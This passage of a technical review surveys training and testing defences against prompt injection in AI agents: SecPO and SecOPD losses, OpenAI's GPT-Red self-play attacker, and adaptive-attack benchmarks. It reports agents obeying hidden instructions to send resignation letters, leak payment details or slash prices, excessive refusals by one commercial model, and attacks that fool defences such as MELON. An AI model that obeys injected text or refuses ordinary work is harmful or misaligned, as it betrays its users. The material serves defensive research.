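Here *π*₀, the reference, is a frozen copy of the undefended model, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss gets lower as the model favours *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ more strongly relative to the reference.

Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising

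E[*r*(*x*′, *y*)] − *β* KL( *π*(· | *x*′) ‖ *π*₀(· | *x*′) )

where *r* rewards secure responses and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference's. The second term is there to preserve the model's abilities, and *β* sets its strength. In ordinary uses of DPO this is sensible, because the reference is a competent model. But on an injected input, the reference is the model that follows the injection. The penalty therefore discourages the trained model from moving away from the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

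A better reference would be an ideal model, or oracle, that meets two conditions:

- **Security:** it responds to an injected input as if the injection were absent, so *π*_oracle(· | *x*′) = *π*_oracle(· | *x*).
- **Usefulness:** it responds to a clean input *x* as the undefended model does, so *π*_oracle(· | *x*) = *π*₀(· | *x*).

Together they give

*π*_oracle(· | *x*′) = *π*₀(· | *x*).

Nobody has such a model, but the right-hand side is easy to compute in training. The developer made the injected input from a clean one, so they can give the clean one to the undefended model and read off the probabilities. Substituting these into DPO gives the SecPO loss:

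−log *σ*( *β* log [*π*(*y*⁺ | *x*′) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / *π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

In practice, the only change is that the frozen model receives *x* instead of *x*′. In runs on the same data without adversarial training, DPO lowered the log-probability of the hijacked response to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

The proof that this loss matches the oracle objective assumes unlimited data and model capacity. It also assumes that preferences follow a standard statistical model, Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the training pairs, which have fixed labels, fit this model. The derivation makes the loss worth trying, but the case for using it depends on the experiments.

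### Which examples the new loss emphasises

For any one example, SecPO and DPO push the model's weights in the same direction. They differ in how hard they push. Let *m* be the DPO margin, the whole expression inside *σ* in the DPO loss. It starts at zero, when the model and the reference are identical, and grows as the model learns to favour the good response. Let Δ measure how far the injection shifts the undefended model towards the hijacked response:

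Δ = log [*π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*′) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*′)] − log [*π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)]

The SecPO margin is then *m* − *β*Δ, and the ratio of SecPO's gradient to DPO's is

(1 + exp(*m*)) / (1 + exp(*m* − *β*Δ)).

If an injection has *β*Δ = 5, then Δ is 50, because Chen and colleagues set *β* to 0.1. That shift is large for one word but modest for a whole response, whose log-probability can have a magnitude of several hundred. Each loss multiplies the shared gradient by the weight in the table.

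| DPO margin *m* | SecPO margin | Weight under DPO | Weight under SecPO | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 1.99 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.047 | 0.881 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.269 | 109 |

At the start of training, SecPO updates the model about twice as strongly as DPO does. By *m* = 3, DPO has almost stopped updating it, because the model is already much better than the hijacked reference. SecPO continues because its margin is still −2, which means that the model favours the hijacked response more than an undefended model would if the injection were absent.

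If an injection does not affect the undefended model, Δ is zero and the ratio is 1. Raising the learning rate would not have the same effect, because it would enlarge the updates for every example alike.

### Attacking the model during training

The other weakness of Meta-SecAlign is that its training injections are simple and never change. SecPO searches for new ones against the model as it trains:

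1. The system takes a batch of ordinary text tasks and picks an instruction from another task as the attacker's goal for each one.
2. It runs a PAIR search against the latest version of the model, with eight candidate injections per task in each of 30 rounds, which makes 240 attempts per task. The first candidates use approaches such as false authority and urgency.
3. The injection with the highest score from the judge model goes into the training example, whether or not it succeeded.
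4. The system updates the model with the SecPO loss, and the next batch faces the updated model.

Chen and colleagues rejected reinforcement learning for finding these injections because the attacker would need retraining as the defender changed. They rejected gradient-based attacks because even the fastest take about a minute of GPU time per example. Search is practical here because the attacker and judge models can handle many requests at once, and each task needs only one response, whereas an attempt against an agent can take many tool calls. The search still involves about 4.6 million responses for 19,157 examples. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 high-end data-centre GPUs (H200s).

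To train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the injections found against Llama, so they needed no further search. Training took seven hours on eight H200s. They also released the injections, so other developers can skip the search, which takes the most compute.

### Results on text tasks and agents

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models with attacks they had not used in training. ASR@800 is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeds. The first two attacks in the table had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith had ten. All results are on 1,024 SEP cases.

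| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | With adversarial training | With adversarial training and SecPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

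On Llama, stronger training attacks produced most of the improvement, and the new loss then more than halved the remaining vulnerability. On Qwen, the new loss helped more than the training attacks did in defending against genetic search, perhaps because those attacks had been found against a different model. Against PISmith, training on the reused attacks alone removed most of Qwen's vulnerability. The average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following barely changed for either model.

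None of the training examples involved an agent using tools. The robustness carried over anyway, as these results for Qwen3.6-27B show:

| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo ASR@800, genetic search | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDojo benign utility | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn benign utility | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
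| DTaP attack success rate, static | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP utility under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |

DTaP is a set of 1,838 attacked tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and software. The AgentDojo attack covered 80 task pairs, so 8.8% is seven successes, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. The improvement is far too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues did not run the genetic attack on agents trained with only one of the two changes, so the AgentDojo result does not show how much each contributed. All the AgentDojo agents, including the undefended one, also had a simple protection that repeats the user's request.

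The SecPO agent completed 43 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks, the same number as the undefended agent, though a test of 60 tasks could miss a loss of several percentage points. AgentDyn tests whether an agent can change its plans according to what it reads. In one task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and buy another pair if the rating is below 4.0. The SecPO agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the budget.

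Successful attacks also became more expensive. In AgentDojo, a successful attack took an average of 109 attempts and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 227 attempts and $34.90 against SecPO. The SecPO averages come from only seven attacks, and neither model's averages include money spent on attacks that failed. The median cost rose from $2.56 to $13.20. These sums might deter someone sending injections to thousands of strangers, but not someone trying to steal one company's tax documents.

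### The attacks that remain

Chen and colleagues examined the seven successful attacks on AgentDojo and 140 successful ones on DTaP. The injections often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and the project's README listed additional code as a requirement for the tests to pass. The agent repaired the environment and wrote and ran the additional code, which used a weak cryptographic function.

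In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, which makes the attack harder for the user to notice.

Injections were also more likely to work when their goal was close to the user's task. DTaP has 481 cases in which the injection tries to change something central to the task, such as a diagnosis when the user has asked for one. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with about 6% for the rest. One possible reason is that the training examples take the attacker's goal from a randomly chosen task. The attacker model can disguise such a goal as a required step, but the goal usually has nothing to do with the user's request, and the trained model may rely on that mismatch.

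Some attacks may work without any instruction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a false bug report that leads a coding agent to conclude that it should download the attacker's package. Training a model to ignore instructions in data would not help much here, because the report deceives the agent about the facts.

### Keeping the agent useful

SecPO's results show that training can make an agent robust without making it much less useful, but many other training runs have greatly reduced usefulness. Commercial models can also be too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.5 both resisted every static attack in AgentDyn, but Claude Opus 5.0 completed only 70.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. After inspecting the runs, they attributed much of the gap to excessive refusals.

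One way to avoid this is to score each token of the agent's output. In SecOPD, the model in training responds to an injected input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores the same response as if it had read the clean input. The score for token *z*ₜ is

*A*ₜ = log *π*₀(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₍<ₜ₎) − log *π*(*z*ₜ | *x*′, *z*₍<ₜ₎)

where *z*₍<ₜ₎ is the response so far. Suppose the model in training gives a probability of 0.6 to a word that starts the attacker's task, and the original model, which has not seen the injection, gives it 0.001. The score is log(0.001/0.6) ≈ −6.4, so training makes that word much less likely. Words that belong to the user's answer have similar probabilities in both models and get scores near zero. A response that does both tasks therefore receives a penalty mainly where it follows the attacker.

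SecOPD uses the same target as SecPO's oracle but applies it word by word. On Qwen3.6-27B, it cut the PISmith attack's success rate to 9.0%, while benign utility on AgentDojo fell only from 92.8% to 90.7%. Chen and colleagues found that a different attack, genetic search, still broke the SecOPD model on 86.7% of SEP cases. After they retrained it with SecPO's stronger injections, the rate fell to 34.4%, so the training attacks need to be strong even when the training signal is good.

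Peng and colleagues also note that, as a side effect, their model learns to reason as if the injection were not there, so its written reasoning contains no sign of it. A monitor that reads this reasoning to detect attacks would have less evidence to use.

PIPETTE's defensive training takes the opposite approach and teaches the agent to look for injections openly. Before each action, the agent makes two checks in its reasoning:

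- Does the latest tool output contain an instruction or an attempt to redirect the task?
- Does every planned tool call serve a goal that the user authorised?

The second check lets the agent take facts from a tool output but not new goals. The email agent may copy a date from a message into its summary, but it may not treat a message as permission to send documents. The agent first learns the format of the checks from 384 examples it was prompted to write. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing only the user's task, with a smaller reward from a judge model for making the checks properly. A quarter of the tasks in this stage contain no attack.

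He and colleagues add a token-level reward that depends on two notes, both of which quote the injection. One note tells the agent to ignore it and the other tells it to obey. The agent acts without either note. The system then calculates how probable each token *y* of its output would have been with each note in the context:

*r*(*y*) = log [*π*(*y* | context, "ignore" note) / *π*(*y* | context, "obey" note)]

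A search for tax documents is more probable under the "obey" note, so its tokens get a negative reward, while tokens that continue the summary get a positive one. Comparing two notes in the same format helps cancel any effect of the format. The system subtracts the batch average from these rewards, limits the results to between −2 and 2, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to the score for the whole run. This adjustment is never larger than 0.2, so the outcome of the run usually matters more, but the adjustment gives the agent something to learn from when every run in a group fails.

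He et al. added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B. They tested against the static attack that imitates a chat system's role markers.

| Training | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| Outcome reward and checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| Outcome reward, checks and token reward | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

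The outcome reward accounts for nearly all of the fall in attack success. The checks matter most for usefulness under attack, which rose by 11 percentage points. The token reward brought benign utility above the original level, but the gain is four tasks out of 97, too few to be sure it would recur in another run. It is also unclear how the reward discourages stopping early, since an agent told to obey the injection would not normally stop either.

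The full method avoided the large losses that imitation had caused. Llama-3.1-8B's benign utility rose slightly, from 40.21% to 41.24%, and Qwen3.6-27B completed one fewer of the 97 tasks. When Qwen3.6-27B faced adaptive attacks, genetic search succeeded on 5.0% of the 40 preselected AgentDojo pairs, down from 70.0%, but the agent completed 90.0% of the user tasks, down from 97.5%. The attacker model had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

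### Knowing which content is untrusted

StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, SecPO and SecOPD depend on software outside the model to label untrusted content. The last three put this content in a separate message role and train the model not to follow any instructions there. If the software puts hostile text in a trusted role, this training does not teach the model to ignore it.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right label is usually clear, and they count an email from someone the user knows as trusted. This is risky for an inbox agent because a colleague may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account. Labelling all email as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then ignore instructions from the colleague that the user wanted it to follow.

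Their DTaP test also assumed perfect labels. In some cases the attacker had added text to the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the test software placed that text in the untrusted role. A deployed agent normally receives its tool descriptions along with its trusted instructions, so its software would have to detect the tampering to label the added text as untrusted. The 7.6% attack success rate on DTaP therefore applies to an agent whose software labels everything correctly.

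## How AI companies repeat discovery and retraining in production

A company has to keep training a deployed agent against new attacks, because attackers change their methods and each new model or tool can bring new weaknesses. OpenAI has described how it does this for its Atlas browser agent and, in more detail, with GPT-Red, an attacker model that helps train its main GPT models.

### The Atlas loop

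In Atlas's agent mode, the agent views web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI demonstrated an attack on it that the company's automated attacker had found. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

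The loop that found this attack works as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a language model by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent.
2. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker model writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
3. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had met the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker model revises the injection using this record. It repeats the simulation several times before committing to a final version.
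5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks found, giving priority to those that the current agent fails to resist.
6. It releases the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) to users.
7. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitors, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards outside the model.

The record in step 3 gives the attacker model much more information than a score would. If an early draft of the resignation attack failed, the record might show that the agent had read the email and judged it irrelevant to an out-of-office reply, so the attacker model could see what to change. Outside attackers have less information because OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full reasoning. The attacker model found attacks that unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps, and some of its strategies had not appeared in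 OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards, in response to a new class of attack found in this way. OpenAI described the process but gave no attack success rate from before or after the update and no measure of benign utility, so its account doesn't show how well the process worked. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the usual confirmation step for sending email was active when the agent sent the resignation email.

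### Training the attacker and defenders together

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and its targets learn at the same time (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

Attackers such as RL-Hammer and PISmith train against a fixed target, so they are out of date once the developer retrains it. Self-play avoids this because the attacker keeps learning as the defender changes, but it requires training both.

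The earlier paper *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a single model that alternated between attacking and defending. OpenAI instead keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that the attack skills stay out of its products.

A round of GPT-Red's training on hidden instructions goes like this:

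1. The system selects a task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and a place to put the attack. The place is usually one tool output, such as the body of an email, and the goal might be to send an API key to an outside server.
2. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place.
3. It writes an attack in a file and tests it on the defender. It gets back feedback from judge models, often with the defender's actions and the probabilities of its output tokens, and edits the file. It can also write code that generates variants.
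4. It submits a final attack.
5. Ordinary code and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules, for example by matching the expected format of the tool output. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
6. Software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task. If the defender stops without doing either, neither model earns a reward.

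The rules in step 5 keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red may change one tool output or a few unimportant files, but not privileged files, such as the one where a user gives a coding agent standing instructions. Without these limits, GPT-Red could earn rewards by editing things that no outsider controls.

OpenAI made most of the training data from tasks it already used to teach its models to browse, read email, call functions or write code. It let the attacker edit part of what the defender would read. The supply of adversarial tasks can therefore grow along with ordinary training.

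### What self-play adds

In a self-play experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker found a strategy, succeeded less often as the defender learned to resist it, and then switched to another. The attacker made crude attempts to override the system message early in training and used more complex attacks later. If the defender improves gradually, the attacker should also have fewer groups of attempts that all fail.

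The researchers compared three attackers: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could query the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. But this experiment used a smaller GPT-5 model and measured only direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. It is therefore only indirect evidence about instructions hidden in email or web pages, where the user is honest, as in the inbox example.

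In early self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse, settling on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target. The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied comes mostly from this test and the researchers' own reading of the attacks, rather than from a count of distinct strategies.

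GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and the defenders it trained against included OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run yet documented. Few other developers could copy the method at that scale.

### How the attacks reach production models

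OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's training partners. OpenAI mixed these attacks in with GPT-5.6's ordinary tasks during reinforcement learning.

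Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. They used the held-back attacks to test whether GPT-5.6 had learned something more general than its training examples.

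Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for previous models. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, and with GPT-5.3 according to the post. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes results for several of these models on two sets of known injections. One set arrives through connectors, which link the model to services such as Gmail, and the other through search results and function calls. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

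| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

The table gives before-and-after rates, which the Atlas post lacked, though for different models and products. The improvement is large, but the models also changed in many other ways between releases, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from training on GPT-Red's attacks.

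In one pair of examples, a user asked for a web tool built from an existing project, and GPT-Red altered a command's output to report that the project's checks were missing a required script. GPT-5.5 added a command to download and run the script, while GPT-5.6 ran the checks without it. SecPO's remaining failures were often of the same type as GPT-5.5's.

### What the headline figures measure

OpenAI's best-known figures for GPT-Red come from different tests. The table adds a fourth result, for indirect prompt injection.

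| Reported result | Type of attack | Model attacked | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84%, compared with 13% for people | Indirect | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios with a successful attack |
| Six times fewer failures | Direct | GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier model | Failures on OpenAI's hardest direct benchmark |
| 0.05% | Direct | GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts |
| 3.77% | Indirect | GPT-5.6 Sol | Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts |

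OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a 2025 competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents. GPT-Red, which had not trained on these scenarios, found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Part of the gap comes from access to the target. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the people when it couldn't query GPT-5.1 and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. The researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

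OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures than its "best production model from just four months earlier" but did not name the earlier model. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, less than three months before the GPT-Red post, so the comparison may be with an older model.

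GPT-Red succeeded in 0.05% of its direct attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the sixfold improvement, this figure concerns users who try to override the developer's instructions, so it is weak evidence about whether a stranger's email can hijack an agent.

The rate for hidden instructions was about 75 times higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists the indirect rates that OpenAI added to its system card in August: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These rates count every query to the defender, including early drafts of an attack, so they understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. They can't be compared with the 84% for GPT-5.1 to measure progress, because that figure counts scenarios rather than queries.

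GPT-5.6 did worse on the attacks held back from its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them, depending on the test. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar result for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, over 90% of which worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 competition, but this is weaker evidence than the mixed results on GPT-Red's strongest attacks because the competition attacks were static and written for other models.

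OpenAI also says in the post that the training left the model's normal capabilities unaffected and that it tested for excessive refusals. It gives no figures for either, so readers can't compare any loss of usefulness with the losses reported for other training methods.

### Stated limits, and the problem of grading with one's own attacker

GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation. According to MIT Technology Review, it is not very good at attacks that involve a back-and-forth with the target, which human attackers would manage easily. The tests also limit the attacker to a single message or a small set of files. An email agent that corresponds with strangers could face an attacker who builds trust over several messages, and these results don't cover that case.

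Scoring errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from reaching 100%. OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards that surround its deployed agents, so real attackers should succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

A more basic concern is that GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and also ran most of the tests. If it overlooks a kind of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against it and GPT-Red's tests don't reveal the gap. Holding back whole datasets from training only partly addresses this, because GPT-Red wrote the attacks for those too. OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

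Results for the next model give some idea of how much this matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attempts in the GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also published results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

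Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's own test was 0.21% per attempt. At that average rate, 15 attempts could produce a success in at most about 3% of scenarios (15 × 0.21%). Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, so they worked on Astra at least 2.7 times as often per attempt. We would expect such a gap if Astra had partly learned patterns specific to OpenAI's attacker. It isn't proof, because Gray Swan selected its attacks and used different tasks, and the same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol shows no such gap. Astra was considerably more robust than Sol in both tests, but Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of Astra's advantage in that test.

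OpenAI uses a better check for jailbreaks, in which half of the prompts in Astra's fixed tests came from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data. Testing indirect prompt injection with a separate attacker like this would show more directly whether robustness carries over to attackers not used in training.

An in-house attacker may also find attacks only shortly before outsiders do. One of GPT-Red's most effective discoveries was text that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts at a direct version of this attack, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. MIT Technology Review reports that an unconnected team found a very similar attack at around the same time, in a competition that OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first.

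### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google also use automated attacks or adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues say developers commonly reward a model for resisting attacks collected from human red-teamers, prompted language models or real attackers, and they cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. They argue that these collections are too small, so models learn the particular attacks in them and remain vulnerable to adaptive ones. They place Google's 2025 study of Gemini among earlier work that used prompted attackers or trained attackers for narrow goals in a few environments. Their account is a competitor's view of work from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how either company trains its models now. Google describes its defence of Workspace as continuous, so it too repeats at least part of the process.

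### When to retrain and what to fix first

A new class of successful attack prompted OpenAI to update Atlas. This is a better trigger than the number of successes, which may all come from one trick. OpenAI can also reproduce attacks it observes in the wild and use them to start a round of discovery and retraining. It doesn't say how often an attack must succeed before retraining begins. A sensible rule for other teams would be to retrain when a new strategy works repeatedly on the current agent and leads to an action that would cause real harm.

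One example is not enough for retraining. When people find a new attack, OpenAI sometimes gives it to GPT-Red and asks for all the variations. A team that does this should set aside some of the variations, preferably the strongest, before training, as Wallace and colleagues did.

While the team prepares the training data, it can often reduce the risk from outside the model by withdrawing a tool, blocking a destination or changing the agent's instructions. OpenAI puts its confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask for the user's approval, in the system message, partly so that it can update the policy quickly. In simulated workplace tasks, adding this policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. OpenAI built these tasks around ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the results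 show how much a change of text can achieve without retraining, but not how well the policy would stop an injection. Astra's rate was already 3.4% without the policy and fell only to 3.0% with it.

Some weaknesses need a permanent fix outside the model. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in its office and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It used invented metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. A model can't reliably check a sender's identity from the text of a message, but the software around it can look up which account sent the message. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against what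 the authenticated user may do.

Safeguards outside the model can do little against other attacks. In one of GPT-Red's tests, a user asked for a PDF agenda for a children's sports camp, and a search result contained instructions to include payment details for the attacker's bank account. GPT-5.1 added the payment details to the agenda. The user's task required writing the PDF, so restricting the agent's tools would not have helped. GPT-5.6 recognised the injection and ignored it. Retraining deserves priority for attacks of this type.

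After retraining, the team needs to check that the new checkpoint hasn't become worse at something else. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests and also runs new rounds of automated attacks. The new attacks are needed because the old ones can only show that a known weakness has returned. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report of regressions in jailbreak resistance in the two GPT-6.2 models, which it released in November. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. Resistance to prompt injection could also regress, so the team should test each release even if the previous one did well. It should also repeat its tests of ordinary tasks, including some in which the agent must follow an instruction in a tool output.

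A regression test must be hard enough to detect when a model gets worse. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on that update, includes only one prompt injection result, a score of 100% on the connectors test. Earlier ChatGPT models had scored between 99.8% and 100%, so the test could reveal a serious decline but not a small change in resistance to stronger attacks. OpenAI later dropped the test because recent models had saturated it. Small tests have a similar weakness, since an agent that resists all 300 attacks could still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

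The August update did not apply to Codex or ChatGPT Work, which kept the July versions of GPT-5.6. Those versions have the same names as the new ones. A team in this position has to record which checkpoint each product uses and test each one separately, with that product's own tools and safeguards.

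## Testing the trained agent against attackers who adapt

A retrained agent has to withstand attackers who see one attempt fail and try something else. Many published tests don't measure this because they use static attacks, so an agent can pass by recognising old injections.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, input filters, trained models such as StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and schemes that rely on a hidden check. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence raised the ASR above 90% for most of the 12.

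The attack on the agents used a genetic search on 80 AgentDojo cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections, with up to 800 attempts per case.

| Agent | Benign utility | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median attempts to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 56.7% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign, trained from that Llama model | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, undefended | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
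| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, undefended | 72.2% | 0% | 75% | 58 |

(The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded.)

Meta-SecAlign's training removed most of Llama's vulnerability to static attacks, but adaptive search still compromised the trained model in 96% of cases. The training's main benefit against this search was that a typical successful attack took 37 attempts instead of 14.

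### Why static tests mislead

Static injections are public, so developers can train on them or on close relatives, and a model or filter may then learn little beyond their wording. Nasr and colleagues point out that, similarly, training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks gave no lasting protection, and only attacks optimised during training produced real robustness. SecPO follows this approach by searching for attacks during training.

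A static test may also measure the model's own resistance instead of the effect of a defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with no added defence, so the test couldn't show whether adding one would help.

Static attacks can't exploit the design of a defence either. MELON, one of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without information about this check, because some injections happened to work only in the run with the user's original request. When the attacker model had information about how MELON worked, it wrote injections that applied only when the task was not a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

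Many real attackers would have less information and computing power than this one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker that doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask. The attacker plants one injection, learns only how many of a set of user requests ended with the agent compromised, and revises the injection six times. Before each revision, an optimiser model reads a ranked list of earlier injections and writes a diagnosis of why they worked or failed.

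Even this attacker found weaknesses that the static attack had missed. These are the results on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model:

| Defence | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard, an input filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, an input filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, an input filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

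Some system-level designs resisted attacks well. Progent, which restricts tool calls, let 7.7% of attacks succeed on the same model. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced benign utility the most on four of the five main models. These designs limit what the agent can do, so rewording an injection does little to help the attacker. ROPE, another design that tracks data, did well too, but some of AutoDojo's developers created it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

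Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted content, because the attack was bound to fail against those defences in most cases. Their result is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, filters or training on fixed attacks, but not against every defence.

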